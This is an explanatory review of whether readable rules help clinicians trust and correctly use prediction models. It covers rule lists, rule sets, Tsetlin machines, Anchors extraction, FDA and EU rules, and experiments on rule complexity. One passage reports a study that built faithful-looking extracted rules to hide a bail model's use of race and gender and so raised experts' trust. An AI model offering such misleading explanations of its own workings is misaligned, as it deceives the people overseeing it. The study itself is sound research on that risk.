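# Do readable rules help clinicians trust and correctly use prediction models?

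## What are readable rules, and why might they help clinicians?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates a patient's chance of a condition or outcome from recorded data. Heart-risk calculators are a familiar example. One described in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on software for clinicians uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain, to estimate the risk of future cardiovascular events. A doctor considers the result when deciding whether to prescribe a drug, order more tests or change nothing.

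That program could calculate its prediction in many ways, such as with a weighted sum, a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, or a set of rules. A rule is an if-then statement that gives or supports a prediction when its conditions hold for a patient. A made-up rule for the heart program is "if the patient smokes and systolic blood pressure is above 160, predict high risk". Each test in the rule, such as "smokes", is a condition, and so is its negation, "does not smoke". Conditions joined by AND form a clause. In Tsetlin machines, one family of models, each clause votes on the prediction. A rule-based classifier is any model learned from data that computes its predictions from rules.

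Such a classifier can be very short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents one with three rules that predicts from age and number of past crimes whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. An algorithm found the rules in data, and they predict about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that is widely used in US courts and needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that the three rules look like a rule of thumb that somebody made up without data. People in a hospital could make the same mistake, because they can't tell from a rule's wording where it came from.

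### Three kinds of rule

The model's own rules are the ones a rule-based classifier uses to compute its prediction. If the heart program is such a classifier and the smoking rule applies to a patient, the program uses that rule to calculate the patient's prediction.

Extracted rules, by contrast, are produced afterwards by a program to approximate what an opaque model does. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) used a method of this kind, which uses only the opaque model's outputs to build nested if-then statements that mimic them. The outer "if" picks out a group of people, and the inner rules give the predictions for that group.

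People also write rules from medical knowledge, without training a model. For example, the FDA's guidance mentions software that warns a doctor not to give a non-selective beta-blocker to a patient with asthma. Clinical decision rules are similar. The standard example is the Ottawa ankle rules, which help to decide whose injured ankle needs an X-ray. Researchers derived them from patient data and validated them for use at the bedside.

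Fidelity is the share of cases in which an extracted rule or set of rules gives the same output as the model it describes. If the extracted rules match the heart program on 900 of 1,000 patients, their fidelity is 90%. In symbols, fidelity is 1 − P(*E*(*x*) ≠ *B*(*x*)), where *E* is the extracted rules, *B* is the model and *x* is a patient drawn from the population. Fidelity compares the rules with the model, not with what later happened to the patient, so rules can have high fidelity to a bad model. Fidelity is rarely in question for a model's own rules, because a model that is its own explanation has fidelity by design, as Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) note in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*.

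High fidelity leaves two problems. First, users don't know which cases the explanation gets wrong. In Rudin's example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. Second, an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Suppose the heart program relies on smoking, and nearly every smoker in the hospital's records also has a code for chronic cough. An extracted rule about coughing could then reproduce almost all of the program's outputs without mentioning smoking. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that extracted rules can agree with a model on every case and still lead people to accept a model whose actual inputs they would reject. This is compatible with Rudin's statement that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity", because Rudin means fidelity to the model's calculation, while Lakkaraju and Bastani count only outputs. Markus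 and colleagues are closer to Rudin, since they require an explanation to contain enough information to compute the output and to be true to the model.

For these reasons, a result about one kind of rule need not hold for another. An absurd condition in a model's own rules is a fault in the model, but an absurd condition in an extracted rule may only be a fault of the extraction. Extracted rules that look sensible also don't show that the model behind them is sound. Expert-written rules come with medical reasons, and clinicians may have known them since medical school, so doctors' willingness to use the Ottawa ankle rules is weak evidence that they would follow a rule an algorithm recently found in hospital records.

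Learned rules also record associations, which may not be causal. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote a well-known case in which a model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, a rule no physician would have written. Asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care.

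### Understanding, trust and reliance

Understanding a model means being able to say what it will predict and which inputs determine the prediction. A researcher tests this by describing a new patient and asking the clinician what the model will output, not by asking whether the clinician feels they understand the model.

Trust is a clinician's stated belief that the model is reliable. Reliance is whether the clinician follows or overrides its prediction. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows correct predictions and overrides incorrect ones. Following an incorrect prediction is over-reliance. The FDA uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and includes under it both following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt came.

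Trust can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose the heart program labels 100 patients as high or low risk and gets 80 right. At first the doctors see only the label. They follow 70 of the 80 correct labels and override 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 82 patients end up with the correct label. The hospital then shows the rules on the screen. The rules look sensible, and the doctors' average trust rating rises from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The doctors now follow 76 of the 80 correct labels but override only 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so 80 patients end up with the correct label. The change would look like a success in a survey of the doctors, even though two more patients now have the wrong label.

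Those figures are invented, but Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately induced misplaced trust in real experts. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then generated extracted rules that replaced both with inputs people in the field expect, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw the extracted rules than when they saw the model itself. The study measured stated trust, not later decisions, and included no clinicians. It still clearly shows that readable rules can lead experts to trust a model they would distrust if they saw how it works.

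### From the rule to the patient

Readable rules are meant to help clinicians in four steps. The clinician reads the rule and comes to understand what the model does. That understanding leads her to rely on the model appropriately, following it for some patients and overriding it for others. Her patients then do better than they would have without the rule.

Readable rules can fail to help at any step from being read to improving the patient's outcome. A doctor with four minutes for each patient may never open the panel that holds the rules. A doctor who does read them may not understand them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Grote (2023) cites research in which people found it hard to detect glitches even in quite simple readable models, because they had too much information to deal with. Doctors who understand the rules may still be no better at judging when to rely on the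 model. Blackman and Veerapen cite recent findings that clinicians have trouble telling accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, which they think challenges the assumption that a clinician with an explanation will correct the model's errors. Even a better decision may make no difference to the patient, for instance if the treatment would have been the same either way.

Each link therefore needs its own evidence. A test in which doctors correctly predict a model's output supports the second link but gives no evidence for the third. Good decisions, in turn, do not prove that anyone understood a rule, because a doctor can rely appropriately on a completely opaque model if she has learned from experience that it does badly with very old patients.

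### The argument for readable models

Grote credits Rudin with popularising the view that people who make consequential decisions should use models that are readable from the start. Rudin's essay responded to the growing practice in 2018 of building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. It first disputed the belief that opaque models are more accurate. Rudin argued that when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, as in a table of ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once the data have been prepared properly. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results let the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. That benefit went to the model's builders,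 though, and a doctor on a ward cannot go back and correct the dataset.

The essay also points out that judges and doctors often know things that are not in the data. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. With a readable model, they could see the gap and allow for it, as could a doctor who sees that the heart program ignores family history. Rudin also worries about typing errors. A COMPAS form has more than 130 entries, so if each had a 1% chance of a mistake, more than half of all forms would contain at least one. A rule with three inputs leaves far less room for such mistakes.

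Later work has qualified the claim about accuracy. In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues report from their studies of real health records that there is some trade-off between performance and readability, which varies in size between prediction tasks. They still lean towards readable models over explanations added afterwards, because the added explanations may misdescribe the model. Blackman and Veerapen object on mathematical grounds to any general demand for explanation. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can at most equal the best algorithm overall. This is correct, but a hospital chooses between particular models that somebody has managed to build from limited data, and Rudin claims that for those models, readability often means losing almost no accuracy.

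In his reply to Rudin, Grote agrees that models which are interpretable by design are the most promising answer to opacity in medicine, but he lists what their supporters have yet to show. He thinks very simple models such as decision trees are unlikely to match deep learning where it performs best, above all on medical images. His main example is a neural network for mammograms that compares each lesion with typical examples, much as a radiologist would. Its area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of discrimination, was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and nobody had yet shown that it reduced diagnostic errors when doctors used it. Grote concludes that the clinical benefit of such models still needs to be demonstrated. Markus and colleagues had written much the same about explainability as a whole in 2020, and the point recurs in the later work on trade-offs, along with a warning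 that explanations can even lower the joint performance of human and machine.

### Does trust need an explanation?

Some philosophers doubt that clinicians need explanations. Alex John London, as Grote describes his position, compares prediction models with drugs. Doctors know little about what causes many diseases or why many treatments work, but they rightly prescribe a drug when good trials show that it helps. London wants hospitals to judge models the same way, preferably by randomised trials. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that validation, robustness checks, a record of past use and expert knowledge justify a clinician's belief in a model, and that transparency is at most one more safeguard.

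Grote objects that models transfer to new settings less reliably than drugs do. A drug effect found in a well-designed trial often holds for ordinary patients, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many eye photographs ungradable for a model that had outperformed specialists during its training. Grote also complains that London's approach leaves clinicians with little to do except defer. The first objection is a good reason to retest a model at each hospital that installs it, but a weaker reason to show doctors rules, which would not have fixed the poor lighting in Thailand.

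Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Supporters of explanation argue that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with an opaque model's has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. Opponents answer that clinicians can trust a model once they are satisfied that it is accurate and well tested. Blackman and Veerapen side mostly with the opponents. They argue that a doctor who has other knowledge to weigh against a model's treatment recommendation can use an opaque model, while a doctor without such knowledge could not assess an explanation anyway.

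The dilemma leaves out a common situation in between. A doctor may know that one blood pressure reading is too high because the patient was in pain when the nurse took it. That knowledge helps only if she can find out whether the prediction depended on that reading, which a model's own rules would show her. The strongest argument for readable rules is that they could help doctors decide when to rely on a prediction, and an experiment can test this. The argument doesn't support the idea that doctors should trust a model more because they can read it.

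### What regulators ask

Regulators ask for a basis that clinicians can review, which is a weaker requirement than a readable model. Under US law, some software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, the fourth being that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), recommends that makers describe the inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results in plain language, and that the output flag problems such as missing values. It adds that seeing clearly how the logic applied to the patient will help the clinician. Rules could show this, but the recommendations hold "regardless of the complexity of the software", so a well-documented opaque model may also meet the criterion. Software for urgent decisions does not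 meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The heart program would therefore remain under FDA oversight if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act also sets transparency and oversight requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 14* give their current wording. Those who deploy a system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it. Neither the FDA's fourth criterion nor these two articles require a maker to prove that clinicians decide better with an explanation than without one. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex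 III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

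## How do rule-based classifiers turn rules into a prediction?

A rule-based classifier usually has several rules, and more than one may apply to the same patient, so the model needs a procedure for combining them. A doctor who doesn't know the procedure can read every rule correctly and still be wrong about what the model will predict.

Some models use the first rule that applies to a patient, some pool all the rules that apply, and some take a vote among the rules. An invented patient can show the difference. She is a 71-year-old smoker who went home after four days in hospital, where a consultant surgeon removed five tumours from her bladder. Each model must predict whether her cancer will return within three years.

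### Rule lists

A rule list has a fixed order, and the model uses the first rule whose conditions hold. A list for bladder cancer might look like this, with made-up risks:

1. If the patient had more than three tumours and the surgeon was not a consultant, the risk of recurrence is 70%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient stayed in hospital for more than three days, the risk is 55%.
3. Otherwise, if the patient had more than three tumours, the risk is 45%.
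4. Otherwise, the risk is 20%.

Rule 1 doesn't apply to the woman because a consultant operated on her. Rule 2 does apply, so the model predicts a risk of 55% and doesn't check the later rules. She had five tumours, but rule 3 doesn't apply to her because it covers only patients with more than three tumours who were operated on by a consultant and went home within three days.

Readers who see one rule from a list on its own can easily miss that it applies only to cases the earlier rules didn't match. In *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025) give the example of a list that labels an animal a bird if it has feathers and otherwise a chimpanzee if it has two legs. The chimpanzee rule makes sense only if the reader remembers that the first rule has already labelled the birds.

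The same thing happens with medical data. *Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2015) presents a list for breast masses in which the fourth rule gives an irregular shape a 63% risk of malignancy. But the first rule had already covered irregular masses in patients aged 60 or over, and 85% of those were malignant. Across both rules the rate is about 77%, so a radiologist who saw only the fourth rule would underestimate the risk of an irregular shape.

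Wang and Rudin's lists are "falling" because the risk must drop from each rule to the next. A doctor who only wants to find the patients at highest risk can read just the top few rules. To learn a list, their algorithm first collects single conditions and pairs of conditions that are common enough in the data. It then searches for a good list by swapping, replacing, adding and removing rules thousands of times.

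### Rule sets

A rule set has no order, so two rules with different risks can apply to the same patient. Suppose one rule is "stayed more than three days", and the cancer returned in 54 of the 100 past patients who met it. Another is "more than three tumours", and the cancer returned in 48 of the 80 patients who met it. The woman meets both rules, so the model could predict a risk of 54% or 60%.

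According to Yang and colleagues, most methods described as producing unordered rules settle conflicts between rules with a hidden ranking. They score each rule for quality, for instance by its accuracy, and use the highest-scoring rule that applies. A doctor who sees the rules without the scores can't tell which one produced the prediction.

Yang and colleagues instead used a method called truly unordered rule sets, which pools the past patients who met at least one of the matching rules:

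P(recurrence) = recurrences among patients who met any matching rule ÷ all patients who met any matching rule

If 30 past patients met both of the woman's rules and 18 of them had a recurrence, the pool contains 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 patients and 54 + 48 − 18 = 84 recurrences. Her predicted risk is 84/150, or 56%.

Pooling can give a misleading risk when the patients who meet both rules differ from those who meet only one. If 24 of those 30 had relapsed, the pooled risk would be 78 out of 150, or 52%, which is lower than either rule gives alone, even though 80% of the patients most like her relapsed. The learning algorithm makes this less likely by favouring sets in which overlapping rules have similar risks. In an earlier benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite, the risks were so close that a model could pick one of the matching rules at random.

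Yang and colleagues built a five-rule model that predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care at Leiden University Medical Center will need to return within seven days. The highest-risk rule combines high urea, a sign of poor kidney function, with fast breathing in the last 24 hours, and 22% of the patients who met it returned. Patients who meet none of the rules get a default risk of 6%. No clinicians have tested the rules, and Yang and colleagues say a user study is necessary before deployment.

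### Tsetlin machines

In a Tsetlin machine, half of the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. A clause "fires", meaning that it casts its vote, only if all its conditions hold. Berge, Granmo and colleagues (2018), in *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, give the example of a clause that votes for "allergy" when a patient's record contains the words "rash", "reaction" and "penicillin". The model adds up the votes:

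v = Σ C⁺ⱼ(x) − Σ C⁻ⱼ(x)

Here x is the patient, C⁺ⱼ(x) is 1 if the j-th clause for the class fires and 0 if it doesn't, and C⁻ⱼ(x) is the same for the j-th clause against the class. The model predicts the class if v is positive.

A tiny Tsetlin machine for the woman could have four clauses:

| Clause | Votes | Fires for her? |
|---|---|---|
| stay over three days AND more than three tumours | for recurrence | yes |
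| over 65 AND smoker | for recurrence | yes |
| consultant surgeon | against recurrence | yes |
| NOT smoker AND NOT more than three tumours | against recurrence | no |

The total is v = 2 − 1 = 1, so the model predicts recurrence. A doctor who saw only the consultant clause would expect the opposite. One who saw only a single clause for recurrence would expect the correct prediction, but partly by luck, because two more votes against recurrence would have reversed it.

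*Extending the Tsetlin Machine With Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability* (Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin, 2020) describes a version that multiplies each clause's vote by a weight, a whole number learned during training. If the consultant clause had a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, the woman's total would be 2 − 3 = −1, and the model would predict no recurrence from the same clauses.

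The machine learns its clauses by trial and error. Each clause has one counter for every possible condition and another for its negation. On a counter with 200 positions, for example, positions 1 to 100 leave the condition out of the clause and positions 101 to 200 include it. Training goes through past patients one at a time and moves the counters in single steps.

A clause that votes for recurrence might so far contain only "stay over three days". If a training patient with a long stay and five tumours had a recurrence, the clause fires correctly. Counters for conditions that are true of this patient, including "more than three tumours", then tend to move towards "in", while counters for conditions that are false of the patient sometimes move towards "out". If the next patient also had a long stay, but only one tumour and no recurrence, the clause fires wrongly. Training then moves the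 counters for conditions that are false of this patient, including "more than three tumours", towards "in". Once "more than three tumours" enters the clause, the clause no longer fires for patients like the second one. Clauses that vote against recurrence learn in the same way with the outcomes reversed.

The user chooses two settings for this process, s and T. A higher s tends to produce longer clauses. When a clause fires correctly, a true condition moves towards "in" with probability (s − 1)/s, while moves towards "out" happen with probability 1/s. With s = 4, these are 75% and 25%. T is a target for the vote total, v, which is capped at T and −T. For a patient who had a recurrence, each clause for recurrence learns from the case with probability (T − v)/2T. This probability is one half when the vote is tied and zero once v reaches T, which leaves the remaining clauses free to learn about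 other patients. The contents of one clause therefore depend on what the others have already learned.

### The bladder cancer study

The woman's clauses resemble those in a real model. *AI-Based Clinical Rule Discovery for NMIBC Recurrence through Tsetlin Machines* (Abbas, Soomro and colleagues, 2025) covers non-muscle-invasive bladder cancer (NMIBC), the most common form of bladder cancer. It uses data from PHOTO, a trial at 22 UK health service centres. Of the 539 patients, 330 had complete enough records and three years of follow-up. The cancer had returned in about 40% of those 330.

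The team compared the models by their F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of predicted recurrences that happened, with recall, the share of recurrences that the model predicted. The team averaged the F1 scores for the two classes, recurrence and no recurrence. The Tsetlin machine scored 0.80. XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, scored 0.78, and logistic regression scored 0.60. The EORTC risk tables, a scoring system that doctors already use for this cancer, scored 0.42.

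The lead over XGBoost is too small to mean much. According to the methods section, the held-out test set was 20% of the patients, or 66 people, so one or two patients could account for the difference. (The results caption instead describes averages over cross-validation folds.) Abbas and colleagues also report that the Tsetlin machine correctly classified about 98% of its training patients and 80% of its test patients. They call this minimal overfitting, but an 18-point gap usually means that a model has partly memorised its training data. The lead over the EORTC tables is much larger, but the new models had the advantage of being trained on patients from the same trial, while the tables kept their published scoring. F1 also depends on the threshold the researchers chose between high and low risk.

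Abbas and colleagues print three of the clauses:

- C149: hospital stay over three days AND more than three tumours → recurrence
- C73: EQ-5D score between 0.41 and 0.49 AND surgeon not a consultant → recurrence
- C63: consultant surgeon → no recurrence

EQ-5D is a questionnaire about quality of life. The clauses are short, but the model had 80 of them, or possibly 160, since one is numbered 149. According to *A Tsetlin Machine with Multigranular Clauses* (2019), training encourages up to T clauses to fire for each case. Abbas and colleagues set T to 38, so checking a single prediction could mean reading dozens of clauses. They warn that a clause is not a standalone clinical rule and that doctors should look at all the clauses that fired.

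The study reports no test in which clinicians read the clauses, predicted the model's output or used them to decide about a patient, although one author works at an NHS hospital and the team compared the clauses with known risk factors. The abstract calls the model "ready for real-world adoption", but the discussion says that larger external cohorts and prospective validation are essential first.

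### Can a clause about hospital stay be causal?

Clause C149 links a long hospital stay to bladder cancer recurrence, but the data don't show that the stay causes the recurrence. Patients stay longer if the operation was difficult, if complications followed or if they were already frail, and any of these could go with a higher risk of recurrence. Some hospitals may also keep patients longer than others do. Abbas and colleagues mention most of these possibilities and treat the link as a hypothesis.

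If a hospital took clause C149 as advice and sent everyone home by the third day, the clause would never fire and the predicted risks would fall, but the cancers could return as often as before. The clause doesn't show how much the stay matters either, because it also requires more than three tumours, which is an established risk factor. To find out what the stay adds, a researcher would have to compare long and short stays among patients with similar tumours, and even a clear difference would not show that longer stays cause recurrence.

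The clause could still be useful if the pattern holds at other hospitals. Doctors could check such patients more often after they go home, since doing so requires only that a long stay predicts recurrence.

The consultant clause is more plausibly causal, since a skilled surgeon may leave less tumour behind. Abbas and colleagues cite an analysis of the same trial in which patients of more experienced surgeons had a 40% lower rate of recurrence at any given time (hazard ratio 0.60). But hospitals may assign easy or difficult cases to particular surgeons, and the clause contains no information about those assignments.

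One rule in the Leiden model predicts a 13% risk of return to intensive care for patients who had at least six potassium measurements in their first 24 hours and had not had heart or chest surgery. The rule uses the number of tests, not their results. Staff probably test unstable patients more often, so testing them less would not keep them out of intensive care.

*Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets* (Valente, Paredes and Henriques, 2021) recommends rules partly because they describe "cause-effect relationships" intelligibly. This is true of rules that experts write from knowledge of the causes, but a learned rule, like the one about asthma and pneumonia, may not describe a causal relationship.

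### Do readable models lose accuracy?

The bladder cancer result fits Rudin's claim that readable models often lose almost no accuracy, but other comparisons are less favourable. Two of the results below use AUROC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than for one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Study and outcome | Rule-based model | Its score | Best other model |
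|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Rudin: hospital readmission within 30 days | list of 6 or 7 rules | AUROC 0.80 | 0.82 (logistic regression) |
| Yang and colleagues: return to intensive care within 7 days | set of 5 rules | AUROC 0.705 | 0.752 (XGBoost) |
| Abbas and colleagues: bladder cancer recurrence | Tsetlin machine, 80 clauses | F1 0.80 | 0.78 (XGBoost) |

Wang and Rudin also tried their lists on four public datasets and lost between 0.03 and 0.06 of AUROC against the best alternative.

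*EXPLORE*, a paper named after its algorithm, is the most direct test of the trade-off in health records. The algorithm searches exhaustively for the best short rule, whereas most methods build a rule one step at a time and may miss a better one. Its rules consist of clauses joined by OR, so the model predicts the outcome if any clause holds. Rijnbeek and Kors introduced the search in *Finding a Short and Accurate Decision Rule in Disjunctive Normal Form*, where it matched or beat eight other rule learners while producing much smaller models. The newer study scaled the search up to Dutch primary care records. On five prediction tasks, it compared EXPLORE's rules, which used at most five predictors, with seven other algorithms, including opaque ones.

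LASSO, random forests and XGBoost consistently had the best AUROC. Decision trees and EXPLORE came next, ahead of three other algorithms. The gap varied between tasks.

LASSO, one of the models that outperformed EXPLORE, is a weighted sum that anyone can write down and check. Its success suggests that EXPLORE's rules lost accuracy because they were so short, and that recovering it did not require an opaque model. Tsetlin machines also support this, since they can match XGBoost's accuracy by using many more clauses than a doctor would want to read. A hospital may have to choose between a rule that fits on a card and a longer, more accurate model that can still be inspected.

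*EXPLORE* also found that, depending on the task, between 1,381 and 20,320 different rules performed almost as well as the best short rule. These rules varied widely in content and in how well they worked on new data. Developers can therefore pick a rule that fits medical knowledge, but doctors shouldn't treat the conditions in that rule as the true risk factors, because many other rules could have taken its place.

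### Extracting a rule from an opaque model

A hospital that chooses an opaque model can still extract rules from it afterwards. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a popular method that produces one rule to explain one prediction. Suppose a neural network predicts recurrence for the woman with five tumours. Anchors starts with an empty rule and tries adding each fact about her, such as "smoker" or "more than three tumours". For each candidate rule, it generates artificial patients who share that fact and takes their other values from real records. It then runs the network on these patients and measures how often the prediction is still recurrence. It keeps the best candidates, adds another condition to each and tests them again, until the prediction stays the same for a set share of the patients who fit a rule, normally 95%. If several rules qualify, Anchors picks the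 one that applies to the most cases.

The result might be "more than three tumours AND stay over three days". Ribeiro and colleagues call such a rule a sufficient condition for the prediction. In symbols, a rule A that holds for patient x is an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ 0.95

where f is the opaque model and z is a random artificial patient. Since Anchors estimates this probability from a sample, there is also a small chance that a rule falls short of it.

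"Sufficient" here means sufficient for the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The rule doesn't cover patients who don't meet it, and the network may predict recurrence for many of them too. The 95% refers to artificial patients, and combining one person's tumours with another person's record can create patients no hospital would see.

Many anchors apply to few people. In tests on income, reoffending and loan data with three kinds of model, the average anchor covered between 1% and 29% of new cases. Anchors are longest for cases near the model's dividing line. When one model gave a man a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor needed nine conditions. This is awkward for medicine, because doctors may most want an explanation when the prediction is borderline.

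Anchors helped people recognize when they didn't know what a model would predict. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output for new cases or answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction 43% of the time and were always right when they did. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, a feature attribution method, made a prediction 89% of the time and were right in 68% of those cases. After a second anchor, students made predictions more often, but their accuracy fell to 87%. None of these participants were clinicians, though other researchers have since asked clinicians to rate Anchors rules.

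A mathematical result limits what anyone can conclude from an anchor. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity is how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, anchors are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Roughly speaking, a very deep tree can give any particular patient a different output and still give the same output for 95% of the people who meet the rule.

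An anchor that fails this strict standard can still be useful. For example, a doctor who knows that the network predicts recurrence for 95% of patients with many tumours and a long stay can tell what it will probably predict for the next such patient.

### What the rules leave out

A doctor can read all of a model's own rules and still miss things that affect the prediction, such as the weight given to each rule's vote. Abeyrathna and colleagues found that weights let a Tsetlin machine use 6.5 times fewer conditions on average, so the rules become shorter but more of the model is in the weights. In Valente and colleagues' system, the weights change from patient to patient because a separate model estimates how likely each rule is to be right for that patient. In their invented example, two rules predict death, with weights of 66% and 95%, and two predict survival, with weights of 42% and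 54%, which gives a 63% score for death.

Readers can see a rule's thresholds but often not the reasons for them. Clause C149 would not have fired if the woman had gone home after three days instead of four. Clause C73 applies to an EQ-5D score of 0.45 but not to 0.40, which is a worse quality of life on the usual scale. Abbas and colleagues used clinically meaningful cut-offs but let a program tune the number of intervals. One of the Leiden rules requires a mean urea of at least 16.338, which is more precise than any doctor would use at the bedside. Extracted rules have the same problem, and the Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the limitations of Anchors.

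Missing data can change a prediction without any sign in the rules. The Leiden team replaced most missing numbers with the average, so a rule may test a urea value that nobody measured. In a Tsetlin machine, every condition must be true or false. Suppose the woman's smoking status is missing and the software stores it as "not a smoker". The clause "over 65 AND smoker" no longer fires, and the vote on her case becomes a 1–1 tie. The version that Abeyrathna and colleagues describe would then predict recurrence because it counts a tie as a yes, while the version in Berge and colleagues' paper would predict no recurrence.

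The rules also don't show whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that among patients with a predicted risk of 60%, about 60 in 100 go on to have the outcome. A vote total isn't a risk, so the woman's two votes to one don't mean that her chance of recurrence is two in three. Abbas and colleagues had not yet checked calibration when they published. Valente and colleagues say that developers should calibrate an average of votes before anyone reads it as a probability. Rule lists and sets print a risk beside each rule, but it comes from past patients, often at a single hospital. Yang and colleagues point out that this figure is easy to check with new data. A hospital can count how many of its own patients who meet the rule came back.

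## What makes a set of rules easy or hard to understand?

A hospital could fill those gaps by showing the weights, the default risks and how missing data is handled next to the rules, but its doctors would then have more to read. Researchers have measured how different kinds of complexity affect readers, usually by giving people rule sets that differ in one respect and recording their speed and mistakes. Most of the participants were students or people paid to take part online.

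### Prescribing for aliens

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most systematic experiments. The researchers wrote rules about aliens so that readers could not rely on what they already knew. In the "clinical" version, a computer had supposedly worked out a personal treatment plan for each alien, and the rules linked symptoms to classes of drugs. A line might read "sore throat and fever → antibiotics or vitamins", and an on-screen dictionary listed the invented drugs in each class, such as Aerove and Adenon for antibiotics. A recipe version had the same logical structure but linked the alien's circumstances to foods. Each question used a new alien and new rules.

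Participants did three tasks:

- Simulation: given the alien's symptoms and the rules, choose a treatment that fits the rules.
- Verification: given a recommended treatment as well, decide whether it fits the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the answer would change if one symptom were different.

Lage and colleagues varied the rules in three ways. One experiment changed the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). Another changed the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. In the bladder cancer example, a developer might define "high burden" as "more than three tumours or a tumour over 3 cm" and then write "high burden" in the rules. The experiment compared rules that use such a name with rules that each contain the full definition. A third experiment kept the length fixed and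 changed how often each input appeared (2 to 5 times).

Lage and colleagues ran two versions of each experiment, for six in total. For each of the six, they recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them to put accuracy before speed. They kept only the 367 of the 900 who passed the practice questions. The participants were lay people, and the only clinical part of the experiments was the story.

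*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier round, which used only the verification task and analysed data from 452 people. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly in each round.

| Change to the rules | 2019, clinical | 2019, recipes | 2018, clinical | 2018, recipes |
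|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Full definitions instead of names | −13.0 | −7.9 | −11.8 | −15.3 |
| One more repetition of each input | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

New concepts slowed people the most. In 2019, going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects had the same direction in both stories and both years, but their sizes differed, with an extra line adding about three times as much time in 2018 as in 2019. According to the text of the 2019 paper, length had a significant effect only in the recipe story, but the p-values in its table indicate the clinical story instead.

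In a study by Lage and colleagues, people answered faster when each rule contained a concept's full definition than when it used a name for the concept, although the researchers had expected names to help. This may be because people could find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones. The result probably applies more to names a developer makes up, such as "high burden", than to words like "sepsis", which a doctor doesn't need to look up.

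None of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 round, probably because participants spent longer on questions they found hard. In the clinical version of the 2018 round, longer rule sets slightly lowered accuracy and extra concepts slightly raised it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people think more carefully.

The type of question mattered more. In the clinical experiment on length, counterfactual questions took 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high. If people got 95% of simulation questions right, for example, they would get about 82% of counterfactual ones right. This weakens the case for readable rules, because a doctor who knows that one blood pressure reading is too high faces a counterfactual question about whether a lower reading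 would change the prediction. Software could let her correct the reading and run the model again, which works just as well with an opaque model.

Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly followed their response times. But Lage and colleagues point out that the ratings may partly reflect pay, because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

Lage and colleagues conclude that developers should worry less about repetition and more about length and new concepts. But overlapping rules can conflict, so developers still have a reason to limit overlap.

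### Lists, sets, trees and tables

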